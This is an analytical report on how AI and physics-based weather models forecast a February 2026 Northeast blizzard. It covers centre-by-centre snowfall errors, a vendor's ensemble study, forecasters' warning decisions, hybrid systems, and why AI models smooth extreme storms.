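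The pairing matters more than the ranking. If the storm had exposed a weakness of AI models in general, the two AI forecasts should have failed together and the two physics-based ones should have succeeded together. Instead, the forecasts divided by the centre that produced them. The snow totals for New York that a forum user read off the 7 a.m. Friday runs divide in the same way:

| Centre | Physics-based model | AI model | Average |
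|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | GFS: about 18 inches | AIGFS: 18 inches | 18 inches |
| ECMWF | IFS: 5.5 inches | AIFS: 8.5 inches | 7 inches |
| Average | 11.75 inches | 13.25 inches | |

Central Park recorded 19.7 inches of snow. On average, the two AI models forecast 1.5 inches more than the two physics-based models, while the two NOAA models forecast 11 inches more than the two ECMWF models. On these figures, the difference between centres was about seven times the difference between AI and physics-based models.

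One likely reason is that each pair starts from its own centre's analysis, and each AI model was trained at least partly on those analyses. However, the pattern comes mostly from one set of runs. For the runs twelve hours earlier, the same calculation gives a difference of only about two inches between the centres and less than one inch between the AI and conventional models, because all four forecasts were far too low for New York.

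The Eyewall compared the models by eye and gave no error figures, so its review can show that a model was much too dry but can't precisely rank models that were close. Its radar estimates also have errors, and it mentions "noise" near the radar sites. In Delaware, the air was warmer and some of the precipitation did not fall as snow, which helps explain why the estimated liquid was so high there. The GFS correctly forecast a lot of liquid over Delaware, but this does not show that it had the right amount of snow there.

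The review also covered shorter-range American models, using runs from Saturday morning and afternoon. The version of the NAM with a 3-kilometre grid correctly showed heavier precipitation in southeastern New England, on Long Island and near Delaware. The older, coarser version did reasonably well but forecast too much in New Jersey, especially in Ocean and Monmouth counties, which got about as much as the rest of the corridor up to New York. The HRRR (High-Resolution Rapid Refresh), a NOAA model that starts a new forecast every hour, slightly overpredicted the areas with two inches of water but correctly showed Rhode Island as wetter than the rest of New England. The IFS still forecast too little precipitation.

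Grid spacing doesn't explain the IFS's failure. The 3-kilometre NAM did better with a finer grid, but the GFS and AIFS also did better with coarser ones.

### How AIFS did against the IFS

There is stronger evidence that AIFS beat the IFS than for any general claim about AI and physics-based models. The two models start from the same analysis, and AIFS did better in several comparisons that used different methods.

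The earliest verdict was that AI had won. In *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, a post on a site hosted by the City University of New York, Sutherland noted that on Tuesday 17 February AIFS showed significant snow for the New York area from Sunday into Monday, while ECMWF's physics-based model showed no storm. Sutherland concluded that "AI prevailed in this latest skirmish" and drew a lesson for business leaders about when to trust new technology.

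The comparison is fair, but it covers only one day's forecasts from one centre. Sutherland did not mention the GFS, which had predicted the storm on Monday. AIFS also stopped predicting the storm on Tuesday night, within a day of the forecast he praised. One of the IFS's Tuesday runs did predict a storm, so whether it failed that day depends on the run. Sutherland and Rosenthal do not contradict each other, because AIFS could have beaten the IFS on Tuesday while the GFS beat both over the week.

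Later runs are stronger evidence. The Eyewall found that AIFS settled on predicting the storm sooner than the IFS, and that its Friday precipitation forecast was somewhat closer to what fell. On Sunday, the IFS still predicted too little precipitation at a lead time of only six hours. The GFS and AIFS each did better than the IFS in most of the cases The Eyewall checked.

That last failure is odd because the storm's track is nearly settled six hours ahead, and a model as good as the IFS would normally get most of the precipitation right. The Eyewall didn't explain the failure, but wrote that it would be interesting to find out why the IFS had done so much worse than other models. An error that persists at such a short range could come from how the model turns rising air into precipitation or from a slight misplacement of the storm's western edge, and the maps alone aren't enough to tell which.

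The margin over the IFS was modest, and AIFS was still far too low for New York on Friday morning.

A small advantage for AIFS is what you would expect from its general record. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most quantities in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Comments published in ECMWF's newsletter also describe machine-learning forecasts as "less jumpy" than physics-based ones, meaning they change less from one run to the next. AIFS forecasts were unsteady in the week before the blizzard, but IFS forecasts stayed unsteady for longer.

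Scores for the same few weeks also show how much the ranking depends on what is measured. On 6 March, the forecasting firm Climate Impact Company's *AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models* compared forecasts for 6 to 10 days ahead over North America. The AIFS ensemble came first and the IFS ensemble typically came second. The GFS and Google's WeatherNext 2 were in the lowest group for temperature near the ground, over both the previous 30 days and the previous seven. The 30 days included the blizzard, for which the GFS had given the best early warning of any single model.

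The firm's main score was the anomaly correlation, which measures whether a forecast has its departures from normal in the right places. If *f* is the predicted departure at each point and *o* the observed one, the score is

*r* = Σ*fo* / √(Σ*f*² · Σ*o*²).

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a worthless one about 0. But a model that predicts every departure at half its true size also scores 1, because the halving cancels out. So a model can lead on this measure and still make its storms too weak. The score also averages over a continent and many days, so one missed storm on the East Coast barely affects it. The IFS did badly on the blizzard, but its ensemble was near the top of the table that same month, so the blizzard doesn't show that the GFS is a better model in general or that the IFS is a bad one.

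### WindBorne's comparison of the ensembles

WindBorne published the only comparison that gives numbers for several lead times. Its study of 1 June 2026 compares two physics-based ensembles, the IFS ensemble and GEFS, with two AI ensembles, the AIFS ensemble and WeatherMesh-6, which WindBorne sells. WindBorne counted how many members of each ensemble forecast a low within 300 kilometres of the storm's actual position, taken from the ERA5 reconstruction, at 7 a.m. New York time on Monday 23 February.

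| Lead time | Start of run (12 UTC) | WeatherMesh-6 (AI) | AIFS ensemble (AI) | IFS ensemble (physics-based) | GEFS (physics-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 17 February | 60% | 47% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 days | 18 February | 72% | 43% | 22% | 42% |
| 4 days | 19 February | 91% | 69% | 25% | 87% |
| 3 days | 20 February | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 days | 21 February | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
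| 1 day | 22 February | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Six days before the storm, both AI ensembles did better than both physics-based ones, the opposite of the press verdict. AIFS had 24 of its 51 members in the circle, and GEFS had five of its 31. Their order changed closer to the storm. They were level at five days, and at four days GEFS was well ahead, with 27 of 31 members in the circle against 35 of 51 for AIFS.

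The single GFS run on 17 February put a deep low near the right place, but only about one in six members of GEFS, the ensemble built on the same model, agreed with it. This fits the low odds of heavy snow that National Weather Service forecasters read from GEFS that day. The GFS was right, but GEFS gave forecasters little reason to believe it until Thursday. One storm isn't enough to show whether the GFS handled the upper-level pattern better than other models did or happened to produce one of the less likely outcomes, which then came true.

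Unlike the others, the IFS ensemble shifted abruptly. For three days, roughly a quarter of its members had a low in the circle. The count then rose from about 13 of 51 on Thursday morning to all 51 on Friday morning. The timing fits Bob Thompson's explanation that better balloon data caused the shift. But AIFS, with the same starting data, already had 69% of its members in the right area on Thursday, so poor data can't fully explain why the IFS ensemble was behind.

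WindBorne drew a stronger conclusion from its results, writing that six days ahead "only WeatherMesh had a storm worth the name". That statement refers to maps of the ensemble average, which make storms look weaker whenever the members disagree about position. If ten members each have a low 40 hPa deeper than its surroundings, in ten places that don't overlap, the average map has ten dips of 4 hPa and no real storm, though every member predicted a bomb cyclone. A shallow average therefore shows disagreement about where the storm will be and doesn't show that the members lacked one.

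The study leaves out single forecasts, which would have weakened the claim. On 17 February, the GFS and AIFS each had a run with a strong coastal storm. The study also describes the other models as having converged by 19 February, but according to its table, three-quarters of the IFS ensemble still had no low in the right area that day.

WeatherMesh-6 is also difficult to compare with the other models because, according to a later copy of WindBorne's page, it uses measurements from the company's own balloons as well as the standard observations. Its lead might come from the neural network, the extra data or both. The company did not test the model without the balloon data, so its result is weaker evidence about AI than the comparison between AIFS and the IFS.

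WeatherMesh-6 starts a new forecast every hour, while most ensembles start one every 6 or 12 hours. WindBorne also evaluated these hourly forecasts and found that the error in the ensemble's average position for the storm fell from 146 kilometres to 88 between 12 and 17 UTC on 17 February. The improvement comes from only six runs in one morning, and successive forecasts from any model can drift towards the right answer by chance.

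The later copy, still dated 1 June, no longer has the table of percentages. In its place WindBorne added a section on Washington, D.C., where the temperature was close to freezing and a small error could turn snow to rain. The company argued that its model had recognised this risk from the start, while most others had been confidently cold. It gave these forecasts for 7 a.m. on 23 February, with precipitation for the surrounding 48 hours:

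| WeatherMesh-6 run (12 UTC) | Temperature | Error | Precipitation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | −0.5°C | −1.0°C | 19.4 mm | +1.0 mm |
| 18 February | −0.1°C | −0.6°C | 9.0 mm | −9.4 mm |
| 19 February | +0.3°C | −0.2°C | 11.2 mm | −7.2 mm |
| 20 February | +0.8°C | +0.3°C | 26.0 mm | +7.6 mm |
| 21 February | +0.6°C | +0.1°C | 20.0 mm | +1.6 mm |
| 22 February | +0.4°C | −0.1°C | 19.7 mm | +1.3 mm |
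| ERA5 | +0.5°C | | 18.4 mm | |

The temperature forecasts were good and improved almost steadily, but the precipitation forecasts did not improve in the same way. The six-day precipitation forecast was the most accurate, the next two had about half to three-fifths of the right amount, and the one after that had 41% too much. This does not fit well with the company's account of a model that found the storm early and then kept improving its forecast. A forecaster would have seen the near-perfect figure of 17 February fall by more than half the next day, and could not have known that the first figure was more accurate.

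The page provides only maps for the other models, with no matching figures, so it can't show that WeatherMesh-6 did better in Washington. Its two criticisms of those models are also hard to reconcile. It describes their six-day forecasts as scattered, with a shallow low, in one passage and as a confident forecast of heavy snow for the Mid-Atlantic in another.

### Why the 300-kilometre test is too easy

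Because the circle had a radius of 300 kilometres, two members could place the storm up to 600 kilometres apart and both count as correct. WindBorne itself estimated that a shift in track of only 80 to 160 kilometres decided whether the big cities had heavy snow.

The areas show how loose the test is. A circle with a radius of 160 kilometres covers

(160 / 300)² ≈ 0.28

of the area of the larger one, and a circle with a radius of 80 kilometres covers about 0.07. If an ensemble's members were spread evenly over the 300-kilometre circle, it would score 100%, but only 28% of them would be within 160 kilometres of the storm and 7% within 80. Real ensembles tend to cluster, so the true shares were probably higher. WindBorne did not publish scores for smaller circles, which would have been more useful.

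Forecasts from the same days confirm the problem. The Thursday morning GEFS run scored 87%, but in the late-night discussion copied into BigEastPhil's thread, National Weather Service forecasters still could not rule out the storm staying well out to sea. By Friday morning all four ensembles scored 100%, but the GFS's single forecast predicted more than three times as much snow for New York as the IFS's did.

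The test also doesn't measure the low's depth. The GFS and IFS lows that Climate Impact Company compared on Friday differed by about 14 hPa in depth, but both would get a perfect score for position.

Scoring against ERA5 is a smaller concern. AI models trained on it may share some of its errors, but this hardly matters when judging a storm's position to within 300 kilometres. It matters more for rain and snow, because ERA5's 18.4 millimetres for Washington is a reconstructed value, not a gauge reading.

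The most serious weakness is that WindBorne chose the storm after it had happened. Its circle is centred on a storm that did occur, so an ensemble scored better the higher the probability it gave that storm. A model that predicted a great coastal storm every week would score 100% on this test but be useless for forecasting. Checking whether WeatherMesh-6's 60% was well calibrated or too high would require looking at every time it gave a 60% chance of such a storm and seeing whether one arrived in about 60% of those cases. WindBorne wrote that its other retrospectives show the same pattern, but it chose those cases too.

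The same caution applies to the GFS. Rosenthal reported that many forecasters doubted it because of its past performance. If it had predicted other large storms that never came, its success in February would count for less. A review of this storm alone can't show how often that happened.

### NASA's simulation and the missing official reviews

NASA also looked back at the storm, using a physics-based model with a far finer grid than any global model forecasters were following. Putman and Partyka (2026), in *NASA's GEOS Model Captures Northeast Blizzard Structure Days in Advance*, ran the agency's Goddard Earth Observing System (GEOS) model with cells as small as 2 kilometres. They used a stretched grid, with small cells over one region and larger ones elsewhere, which lets a global model show local detail without too much computation.

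They started three simulations, 61, 37 and 13 hours before 8 a.m. New York time on 23 February, which they took as the storm's peak. From each one they calculated the image a weather satellite would have recorded, and compared it with real images from the American GOES satellites. The simulated clouds closely matched the real ones in all three cases. They had the comma shape typical of a mature storm, and the cold cloud tops that go with heavy snow were in the right places.

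This shows that a fine-grid physics-based model could reproduce the storm's structure two and a half days ahead, but it is little help in comparing AI with physics-based models. By the time the earliest simulation started, at 7 p.m. on Friday, every ensemble in WindBorne's study already had the storm in roughly the right area, so the hard part of the forecast was over. Putman and Partyka also did not compare GEOS with an AI model or with the GFS and IFS. A good match between cloud images does not show how much snow fell. Putman and Partyka described the model's snowfall totals as accurate and referred to a separate, more detailed brief for the checks against storm spotters' reports.

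ECMWF and NOAA run the competing models and are best placed to explain what went wrong, but neither appears to have published a review comparing the models on this storm. ECMWF keeps a public catalogue of more than 150 severe weather cases, begun in 2013, and picks one each quarter for its newsletter (Magnusson, *ECMWF Severe Event Catalogue*). The spring 2026 issue featured Storm Harry in the Mediterranean, and its contents list has no article on the blizzard (ECMWF, 2026). The nearest American equivalent is the University of Maryland's recap, which draws on satellite data. Separate radar passes measured hurricane-force winds near 70 knots over the ocean and waves more than 8.5 metres high, but these observations do not test the forecasts.

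As a useful test, ECMWF could rerun the IFS and AIFS from NOAA's analysis of Thursday or Friday, and NOAA could rerun the GFS and AIGFS from ECMWF's. If the IFS then produced a blizzard in New York, its error came mainly from its original starting conditions. If it was still too dry, the model itself was at fault, which would also fit its poor forecast six hours ahead.

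## How forecasters weighed conflicting models, and systems that combine them

The Weather Prediction Center first mentioned a possible coastal storm on Monday 16 February, but the National Weather Service's local offices waited until early Friday afternoon to issue watches, less than two days before the snow began. For much of that week the GFS was nearly alone in predicting a major storm. Many forecasters distrusted it, and a false alarm would also have done harm. A forecaster who trusted it on Tuesday would have been right more by luck than by judgement, though the case for trusting it was stronger by late Thursday. Weather agencies are also developing systems that combine physics-based and AI forecasts, but nobody appears to have published how NOAA's version performed in this blizzard.

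### From first mention to blizzard warning

The Weather Prediction Center makes national forecasts, while local offices issue the alerts. A watch means heavy snow is possible, and a warning means forecasters expect it.

On Tuesday 17 February, the national centre marked a threat of heavy snow along the Mid-Atlantic and Northeast coast for 22 and 23 February in its outlook for the next three to seven days, according to the University of Maryland. Forecasters at the Mount Holly office, near Philadelphia, were more reserved that day. They wrote that they were still in the "monitoring phase" and that "all outcomes are on the table", as Weatherboy reported.

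By Thursday, a CNN report carried in NBC Palm Springs' *Uncertain Winter Storm Could Bring Major Snow to Northeast This Weekend* (2026) ranked a glancing blow to the coast as the most likely outcome, followed by a major snowstorm and then a near-complete miss. The Weather Service office in Sterling, Virginia, described "a high energy but low predictability pattern", according to The Washington Times (2026).

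Official forecasts were still cautious early on Friday. At 3:10 a.m., the Weather Prediction Center's *Short Range Forecast Discussion* (2026) gave a 50–70% chance of "at least minor" winter impacts. Bob Oravec, who co-wrote it, later told Bloomberg that no model was perfect yet. That morning, local television channel News 12 predicted 3 to 6 inches of snow across the New York area, with much more possible on Long Island and in central and southern New Jersey.

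The official forecast for New York then rose quickly. The table shows it in four reports: Friday's outlook from Hoodline's *Soaking Friday, Snowy Sunday* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article; a Staten Island forecast that a commenter copied into Rjay's *Winter Storm Threat Feb 22-24th*; a watch relayed in the South Hackensack Police Department's *Winter Storm Watch until 06:00PM Monday* (2026); and a Weather Service discussion reposted in Rjay's other thread on the storm.

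| Time | Area | Official forecast (inches) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Most of New York City | 1–3, with a 30–40% chance of 6 or more | 2 |
| Later on Friday morning | Staten Island | 3–6 | 4.5 |
| Friday, 1:13 p.m. | New York area (watch) | 6–10 | 8 |
| Saturday, 4:21 a.m. | Coast, including the city (blizzard warning) | 14–18 | 16 |

The midpoint went from 2 inches to 16 in about a day, and was still below the 19.7 inches that fell in Central Park.

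The Mount Holly office issued its own watch for much of New Jersey at 1:50 p.m. on Friday (National Weather Service, 2026). By then or soon after, watches extended from the Baltimore area to Massachusetts. Weatherboy's *Winter Storm Watches Up for Northeast Coast; Blizzard Potential Sunday-Monday* (2026) quoted official forecasts of 4 to 6 inches northwest of Interstate 95 and 6 to 10 inches southeast of it, with a caution that the amounts would probably change. At 3:27 a.m. on Saturday, Mount Holly issued warnings for seven areas of northern and central New Jersey (National Weather Service, 2026). That afternoon, an Associated Press story in Fortune, *New York City-area blizzard warning suddenly upgraded, 2 feet of snow possible* (2026), reported that one to two feet were possible in many places.

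Assuming the snow started at 7 a.m. on Sunday, the watch gave New York about 42 hours' notice and the blizzard warning about 27. The New York office was slow to commit to the storm but then moved quickly, issuing the warning earlier than a Weather Service definition quoted in Rjay's thread calls for. That definition reserves blizzard warnings for conditions expected within 12 to 18 hours, and the office expected those conditions on Sunday night, well over 30 hours after it issued the warning.

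New York's sanitation department used the time to prepare 5,000 workers for rotating 12-hour shifts, according to the Washington Examiner. CNN reported that airlines cancelled thousands of flights in advance and that travel bans took effect before the worst of the storm. But it also reported that "a lot of luck" had played into the public's preparations.

### Why the offices waited

David Stark is a forecaster at the Weather Service office in Upton, New York, which issues alerts for New York City and parts of New Jersey and Connecticut. He told Bloomberg, in the story Carrier Management reprinted, that staff held off until Friday because the storm's path was still uncertain. They did not want to "give a false sense of alarm if it's not needed".

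According to the same Bloomberg story, the GFS had not settled the matter because no other model agreed with it and forecasters remained sceptical of its past performance. Amateurs were sceptical too. On Thursday night RU848789, the user who logged model runs in BigEastPhil's thread, wrote that a correct GFS forecast would be "one of the biggest modeling coups ever", given how badly the model had been doing. On Friday morning another user dismissed the "wacky GFS solution". Neither the comments nor Bloomberg's story included figures to show whether the GFS deserved this distrust.

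A simple rule from decision theory shows why the cost of a false alarm matters. Suppose that preparing costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the storm comes. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability *p* of the storm satisfies

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If preparation costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, a city should act on a 15% chance, even though 85% of such alarms would be false. But if each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next one, false alarms do harm beyond the money spent on salt and overtime, and the forecast office should wait for a higher probability. It makes sense to issue a watch at a lower probability than a travel ban because acting on a watch costs less.

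Waiting also has a drawback. CNN cited social science research showing that people tend to cling to the first forecast they hear, even after it changes, and many people in the Northeast first heard that the storm would probably miss them. This tendency gives forecasters a reason to describe a possible major storm early and clearly, but also to avoid an early forecast of two feet of snow that they might have to withdraw.

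Andrew Kruczkiewicz, a researcher at the Columbia Climate School, was watching how forecasters prioritise AI predictions when deciding whether to warn the public. "We're so trained to think anything AI is better," he told Bloomberg, adding that better models do not necessarily make decisions simpler. Forecasters had to choose between models again that same week, this time with the two leading physics-based models in broad agreement. The GFS had at times predicted another significant storm for early the following week, and the IFS had shown something similar, but as of Tuesday 24 February a European AI model showed a lower threat.

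### The National Blend of Models

When models disagree, Weather Service forecasters often start from the National Blend of Models (NBM), which statistically combines forecasts from many models into a single best estimate and a range of probabilities. On Friday morning, Mount Holly's forecasters wrote that "given the uncertainty, our latest forecast stuck closely to the NBM", according to a passage quoted in BigEastPhil's thread.

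A blend dilutes an outlier, as an average of Thursday night's runs shows. RU848789 listed eight global models for the stretch of I-95 between I-78 and the highways just north of Philadelphia. The middle of the GFS range was 12.5 inches, and the midpoints of the other seven averaged 4.4. The average of all eight is

(12.5 + 7 × 4.4) / 8 ≈ 5.4 inches.

The GFS predicted about 8 inches more than the rest, but including it raised the eight-model average by only one inch. The actual NBM forecast along I-95 that night was 4 to 6 inches. The NBM is not a plain average and does not necessarily use the same eight models, but it similarly limits the effect of a single outlier. On Tuesday, its 30–40% chance of four inches or more around Philadelphia had also fallen between the GEFS's 10–20% and the higher odds of the European and Canadian ensembles.

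A forecast in the middle of the models' range makes sense when the middle is the most likely outcome, but it is less useful when a storm will either hit or miss. If half the models predict 1 inch of snow and half predict 13, the average is 7 inches, which none of them predicts. On Thursday night, Mount Holly's forecasters still described both an intense low close to the coast and a weaker one farther out to sea, but thought the outcome might fall in between. On Friday morning, the official forecast for Philadelphia was about 6.5 inches, and the city got 14.

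The probabilities were more informative than the single number. Mount Holly also published a low-end and a high-end snowfall map, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of less snow than the first and a one-in-ten chance of more than the second. RU848789 read the low-end map as showing less than 1 inch everywhere and the high-end map as showing 12 to 24 inches, and thought this might be the widest spread they had ever seen. A commenter in Rjay's thread said the NBM's 25th and 75th percentiles were at least six inches apart around New York City. Philadelphia's 14 inches was within the high-end map's range. Outcomes that extreme should occur about one time in ten, so this one doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong.

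On Saturday the New York office was still forecasting cautiously, with an official forecast of 14 to 18 inches of snow. It expected about 1.5 inches of water at the coast, which equals 15 to 18 inches of snow at 10 to 12 inches of snow per inch of water. The NBM's single forecast was higher, at 14 to 24 inches for the area, and its 90th percentile was two to three feet. But the combined average of the American, Canadian and European physics-based ensembles was only about a foot at the coast, partly because the European ensemble showed the storm farther east. The forecasters blended the NBM with the Weather Prediction Center's forecast and wrote that they wanted "more continuity" between runs before raising their totals.

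### Would trusting the GFS have been good judgement?

How much the GFS forecast should have changed forecasters' estimate of the risk depends on how often the model had correctly predicted such storms and how often it had raised false alarms. Its success in this storm is not enough to show whether they should have believed it.

Bayes' rule shows how much a model's forecast should change the estimated chance of a storm, given the model's record. Suppose the other evidence on Tuesday gave a 20% chance of a major snowstorm, or odds of 1 to 4. If the GFS is three times as likely to predict such a storm when one is coming as when none is, its forecast raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If it is only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to 27%. These ratios are invented, because the accounts of the storm do not give the GFS's real record, but they show how scepticism about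 its past performance could reasonably keep an office from acting.

Forecasters had other reasons to doubt the GFS on Tuesday. Few GEFS members supported its single forecast, and the IFS was changing from run to run. AIFS predicted a strong storm that morning but no longer did that night. A forecaster who issued a watch because of the GFS would have been right, but mostly by luck.

The case for a watch was stronger by late Thursday. In that day's runs, according to WindBorne, the GEFS deepened its low and the AIFS ensemble moved its storm centre back towards the coast. Several other models then moved towards the GFS in their evening runs. A watch at 11 p.m. on Thursday would have given people about 14 more hours' notice, and would have meant only that heavy snow was possible. Issuing it then would have been reasonable, but so was waiting for the morning runs, because Mount Holly's forecasters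 still thought the storm might stay well offshore.

Even then, the GFS's snow totals varied too much for forecasters to adopt them. Its overnight run on Friday predicted about 30 inches for Philadelphia, more than twice what fell.

The Eyewall suggested afterwards that a forecaster who noticed AIFS's strong signal on Tuesday, the IFS's shifting forecasts and the NAM's consistent ones would have had fewer doubts on Saturday, though it added that this was "easier said than done." Blizzard warnings were already out by Saturday morning, so the extra confidence might have raised the snowfall forecasts but would have come too late to change when the first alerts went out.

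### Pooling physics-based and AI forecasts

NOAA's hybrid ensemble, the HGEFS, pools the 31 members of the GEFS with the 31 of its AI counterpart, the AIGEFS. The AI half uses about 9% of the computing that the GEFS needs. NOAA reported, in an announcement that insideHPC reproduced, that the hybrid consistently beat both of its halves on most major measures in initial testing.

Pooling helps when the two kinds of model make different mistakes. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size σ, and *ρ* is the correlation between those errors, the typical error of their average is

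σ√((1 + *ρ*) / 2).

When the errors are uncorrelated, averaging the forecasts cuts the error by 29%. The reduction falls to 5% at a correlation of 0.8 and to zero at a correlation of 1. Shi (2026), a poster on NOAA's evaluation of the AIGFS, describes AI models as having "distinct error characteristics", which a hybrid needs. However, both halves of the HGEFS depend on NOAA's estimate of the starting atmosphere, so they probably share some errors. NOAA was also still working to make the AI ensemble produce a suitable range of outcomes. If its 31 members are too alike, they add much less information than 31 distinct forecasts would.

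No published result shows how the HGEFS handled the February blizzard. WindBorne's comparison included the GEFS but neither the AIGEFS nor the hybrid.

On Tuesday the GEFS gave a 10–20% chance of four inches or more around Philadelphia. If the AIGEFS had given 50%, a hypothetical figure, the hybrid would have given 30–35%, because it takes half its members from each. The pooled chance for a storm always falls between those of the two halves. Pooling helps over many storms, when forecasters do not know in advance which half will be better.

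### Steering a physics-based model with AI

Another approach combines the two kinds of model in a single forecast. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ECMWF's AI model guides the large-scale flow in the IFS, and the IFS computes the detail.

The method treats a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths. Waves longer than about 2,000 kilometres describe the broad ridges and troughs that steer storms, and shorter ones describe sharper features such as fronts and bands of heavy snow. The researchers first ran a special version of AIFS ten days ahead. They then ran the IFS from the same analysis and, at every step of seven and a half minutes, nudged its long waves towards the AI forecast:

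∂*X*/∂*t* = (IFS physics) − (*f* · *g* / τ)(*X*<sub>IFS</sub> − *X*<sub>AIFS</sub>).

Here *X* is either the spin of the wind (vorticity) or temperature adjusted for moisture, and τ is 12 hours. The factor *f* makes the nudging weak at the start of a forecast and stronger over the following hours. The factor *g* turns it off in the stratosphere, where AIFS performs less well. If a long wave is 2°C warmer in the IFS than in AIFS, nudging at full strength cools it by about 0.17°C an hour. The IFS's own physics continues to act alongside the nudging.

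Because the AI model only had to supply long waves, it could use a coarse grid with cells about 120 kilometres wide. But the team trained it on all 137 vertical levels of the IFS instead of the usual 13, which allowed nudging close to the ground. The nudging increased the computing needed for each IFS run by about 13%. Canadian researchers had earlier tried a similar method with GraphCast and extended forecast skill by up to 34 hours.

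Polichtchouk and colleagues tested the hybrid on more than 640 daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. Outside the tropics, its six-day forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary IFS forecasts issued 12 to 18 hours later. In the tropics, the gain was up to a day and a half. The team also counted "busts", six-day forecasts whose upper-air pattern had an anomaly correlation below 40%. These fell from 14 to 9 over North America, from 6 to 3 over Europe and from 12 to 5 over East Asia. The team describes this as roughly a halving, but the reduction over North America was only 36%.

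AIFS was marginally better than the hybrid at large scales outside the tropics and clearly better for precipitation and near-surface temperature through most of the forecast. The hybrid was better for near-surface wind up to five days ahead. Its main advantage is that it keeps the fine structure that AIFS tends to smooth out.

Storm Amy, which brought severe winds to Ireland, Scotland and Norway on 3–4 October 2025, shows the difference. In forecasts made 114 hours ahead, AIFS produced a smoother storm and underestimated the strongest winds over western Scotland, unlike the IFS and the hybrid. The hybrid also predicted the large-scale pattern more accurately than the IFS, and its storm was the closest overall to ECMWF's analysis. The researchers chose this single case to illustrate the method, and they compared the forecasts using maps, without error figures.

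The results are less encouraging for snowstorms. For precipitation of at least 30 millimetres a day, the hybrid improved on the IFS by up to 5% over hills and mountains in summer. It did slightly worse in winter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hybrid also reduced errors in tropical cyclone tracks by up to about 50 kilometres, but the researchers left the tracks of storms outside the tropics, which include nor'easters, for future work.

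In February, nudging might have helped the IFS on Tuesday morning, when AIFS kept the ridge over Canada that the IFS broke down too early. By Tuesday night it might have done harm, because AIFS no longer predicted the storm either. It would have done little to correct the IFS's low precipitation forecasts six hours ahead, because the two models start from the same analysis and have had little time to diverge. The test period includes the blizzard, but the paper does not report on the storm, and the North American region used to count busts ends at 75°W, just west of New York City. ECMWF has made the hybrid forecasts public, so researchers could check whether the runs of 17 to 20 February placed the storm closer to the coast than the ordinary IFS did.

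## Why AI models can miss or soften an extreme storm

An AI weather model might miss an extreme storm or make it too weak for four commonly cited reasons. The model may have learned to average over possible outcomes, its training data may contain too few storms of that strength, its grid may be too coarse, or it may start from a faulty analysis of the atmosphere. Experiments support the first three explanations for AI models in general, but those three explain little about this blizzard. The physics-based IFS does not learn from past weather and has a finer grid than AIFS, yet it predicted less snow.

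### Training on squared error

Developers trained the first generation of AI weather models to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. The best single forecast under this measure is the average of everything that might happen. If *Y* is the outcome and *f* the forecast, the expected error is

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (E[*Y*] − *f*)².

The first term, the variance, measures how much the possible outcomes differ and does not depend on the forecast. The second term is zero when *f* equals the average outcome, E[*Y*], and positive otherwise.

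Suppose a city has equal chances of 24 inches of snow and 2 inches, depending on the storm's track:

| Forecast (inches) | Squared error if 24 fall | Squared error if 2 fall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 484 | 242 |
| 13 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 484 | 0 | 242 |

A forecast of 13 inches has half the expected error of either realistic forecast, although 13 inches never falls.

The same arithmetic applies to every point on a pressure map. Say a storm's centre is equally likely to be at either of two places 500 kilometres apart. In both cases the low is 40 hPa deeper than its surroundings and fades outwards along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 kilometres. The map with the smallest expected squared error has one broad low halfway between the two places, about 28 hPa deep. Pressure changes more gradually across this map, so its winds are weaker too.

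A forecast that puts a deep storm in the wrong place has two errors, one where it put the storm and one where the storm really was. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm has only the error where the storm really was.

Real models only partly blur their forecasts. The possible states of the atmosphere six hours ahead are nearly alike, so there is little to average. They differ more at 72 hours, the longest forecast in AIFS's training, and Moldovan and colleagues found that training on these longer forecasts increased the smoothing. More smoothing can improve a model's average scores, so the team settled on what it called a subjective compromise between accuracy and realism. Real skies are most often clear or completely overcast, but the smoothing leads AIFS to predict those extremes too rarely and partial cloud too often.

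Averaging could explain the low AIFS snow total for New York on Friday 20 February. The middle of the AIFS range that morning was 8.5 inches, which would be the average if there were a 36% chance of 20 inches and a 64% chance of 2 inches. But the IFS, which was not trained to minimise squared error, predicted even less snow.

The earlier AIFS runs fit the averaging explanation poorly. A model that averaged the possibilities would have shown a weak storm for several days and strengthened it gradually. AIFS instead showed a strong storm on Tuesday morning and no longer showed it that night. The share of AIFS ensemble members with a low in roughly the right place barely changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, from 47% to 43%, so the range of possibilities had not suddenly narrowed. The single forecast behaved more like one possible outcome than like an average of them. This is plausible six days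 ahead, because AIFS's training never scored it on forecasts longer than three days.

### Training on the CRPS

An ensemble model can avoid the blurring if its developers train it on a score for the whole ensemble. ECMWF did this for the AIFS ensemble, using a variant of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For *M* members *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>*M*</sub> and an outcome *y*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, give the standard formula as

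CRPS = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *y*| − (1/(2*M*²)) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*<sub>*k*</sub>|.

The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, which rewards spread.

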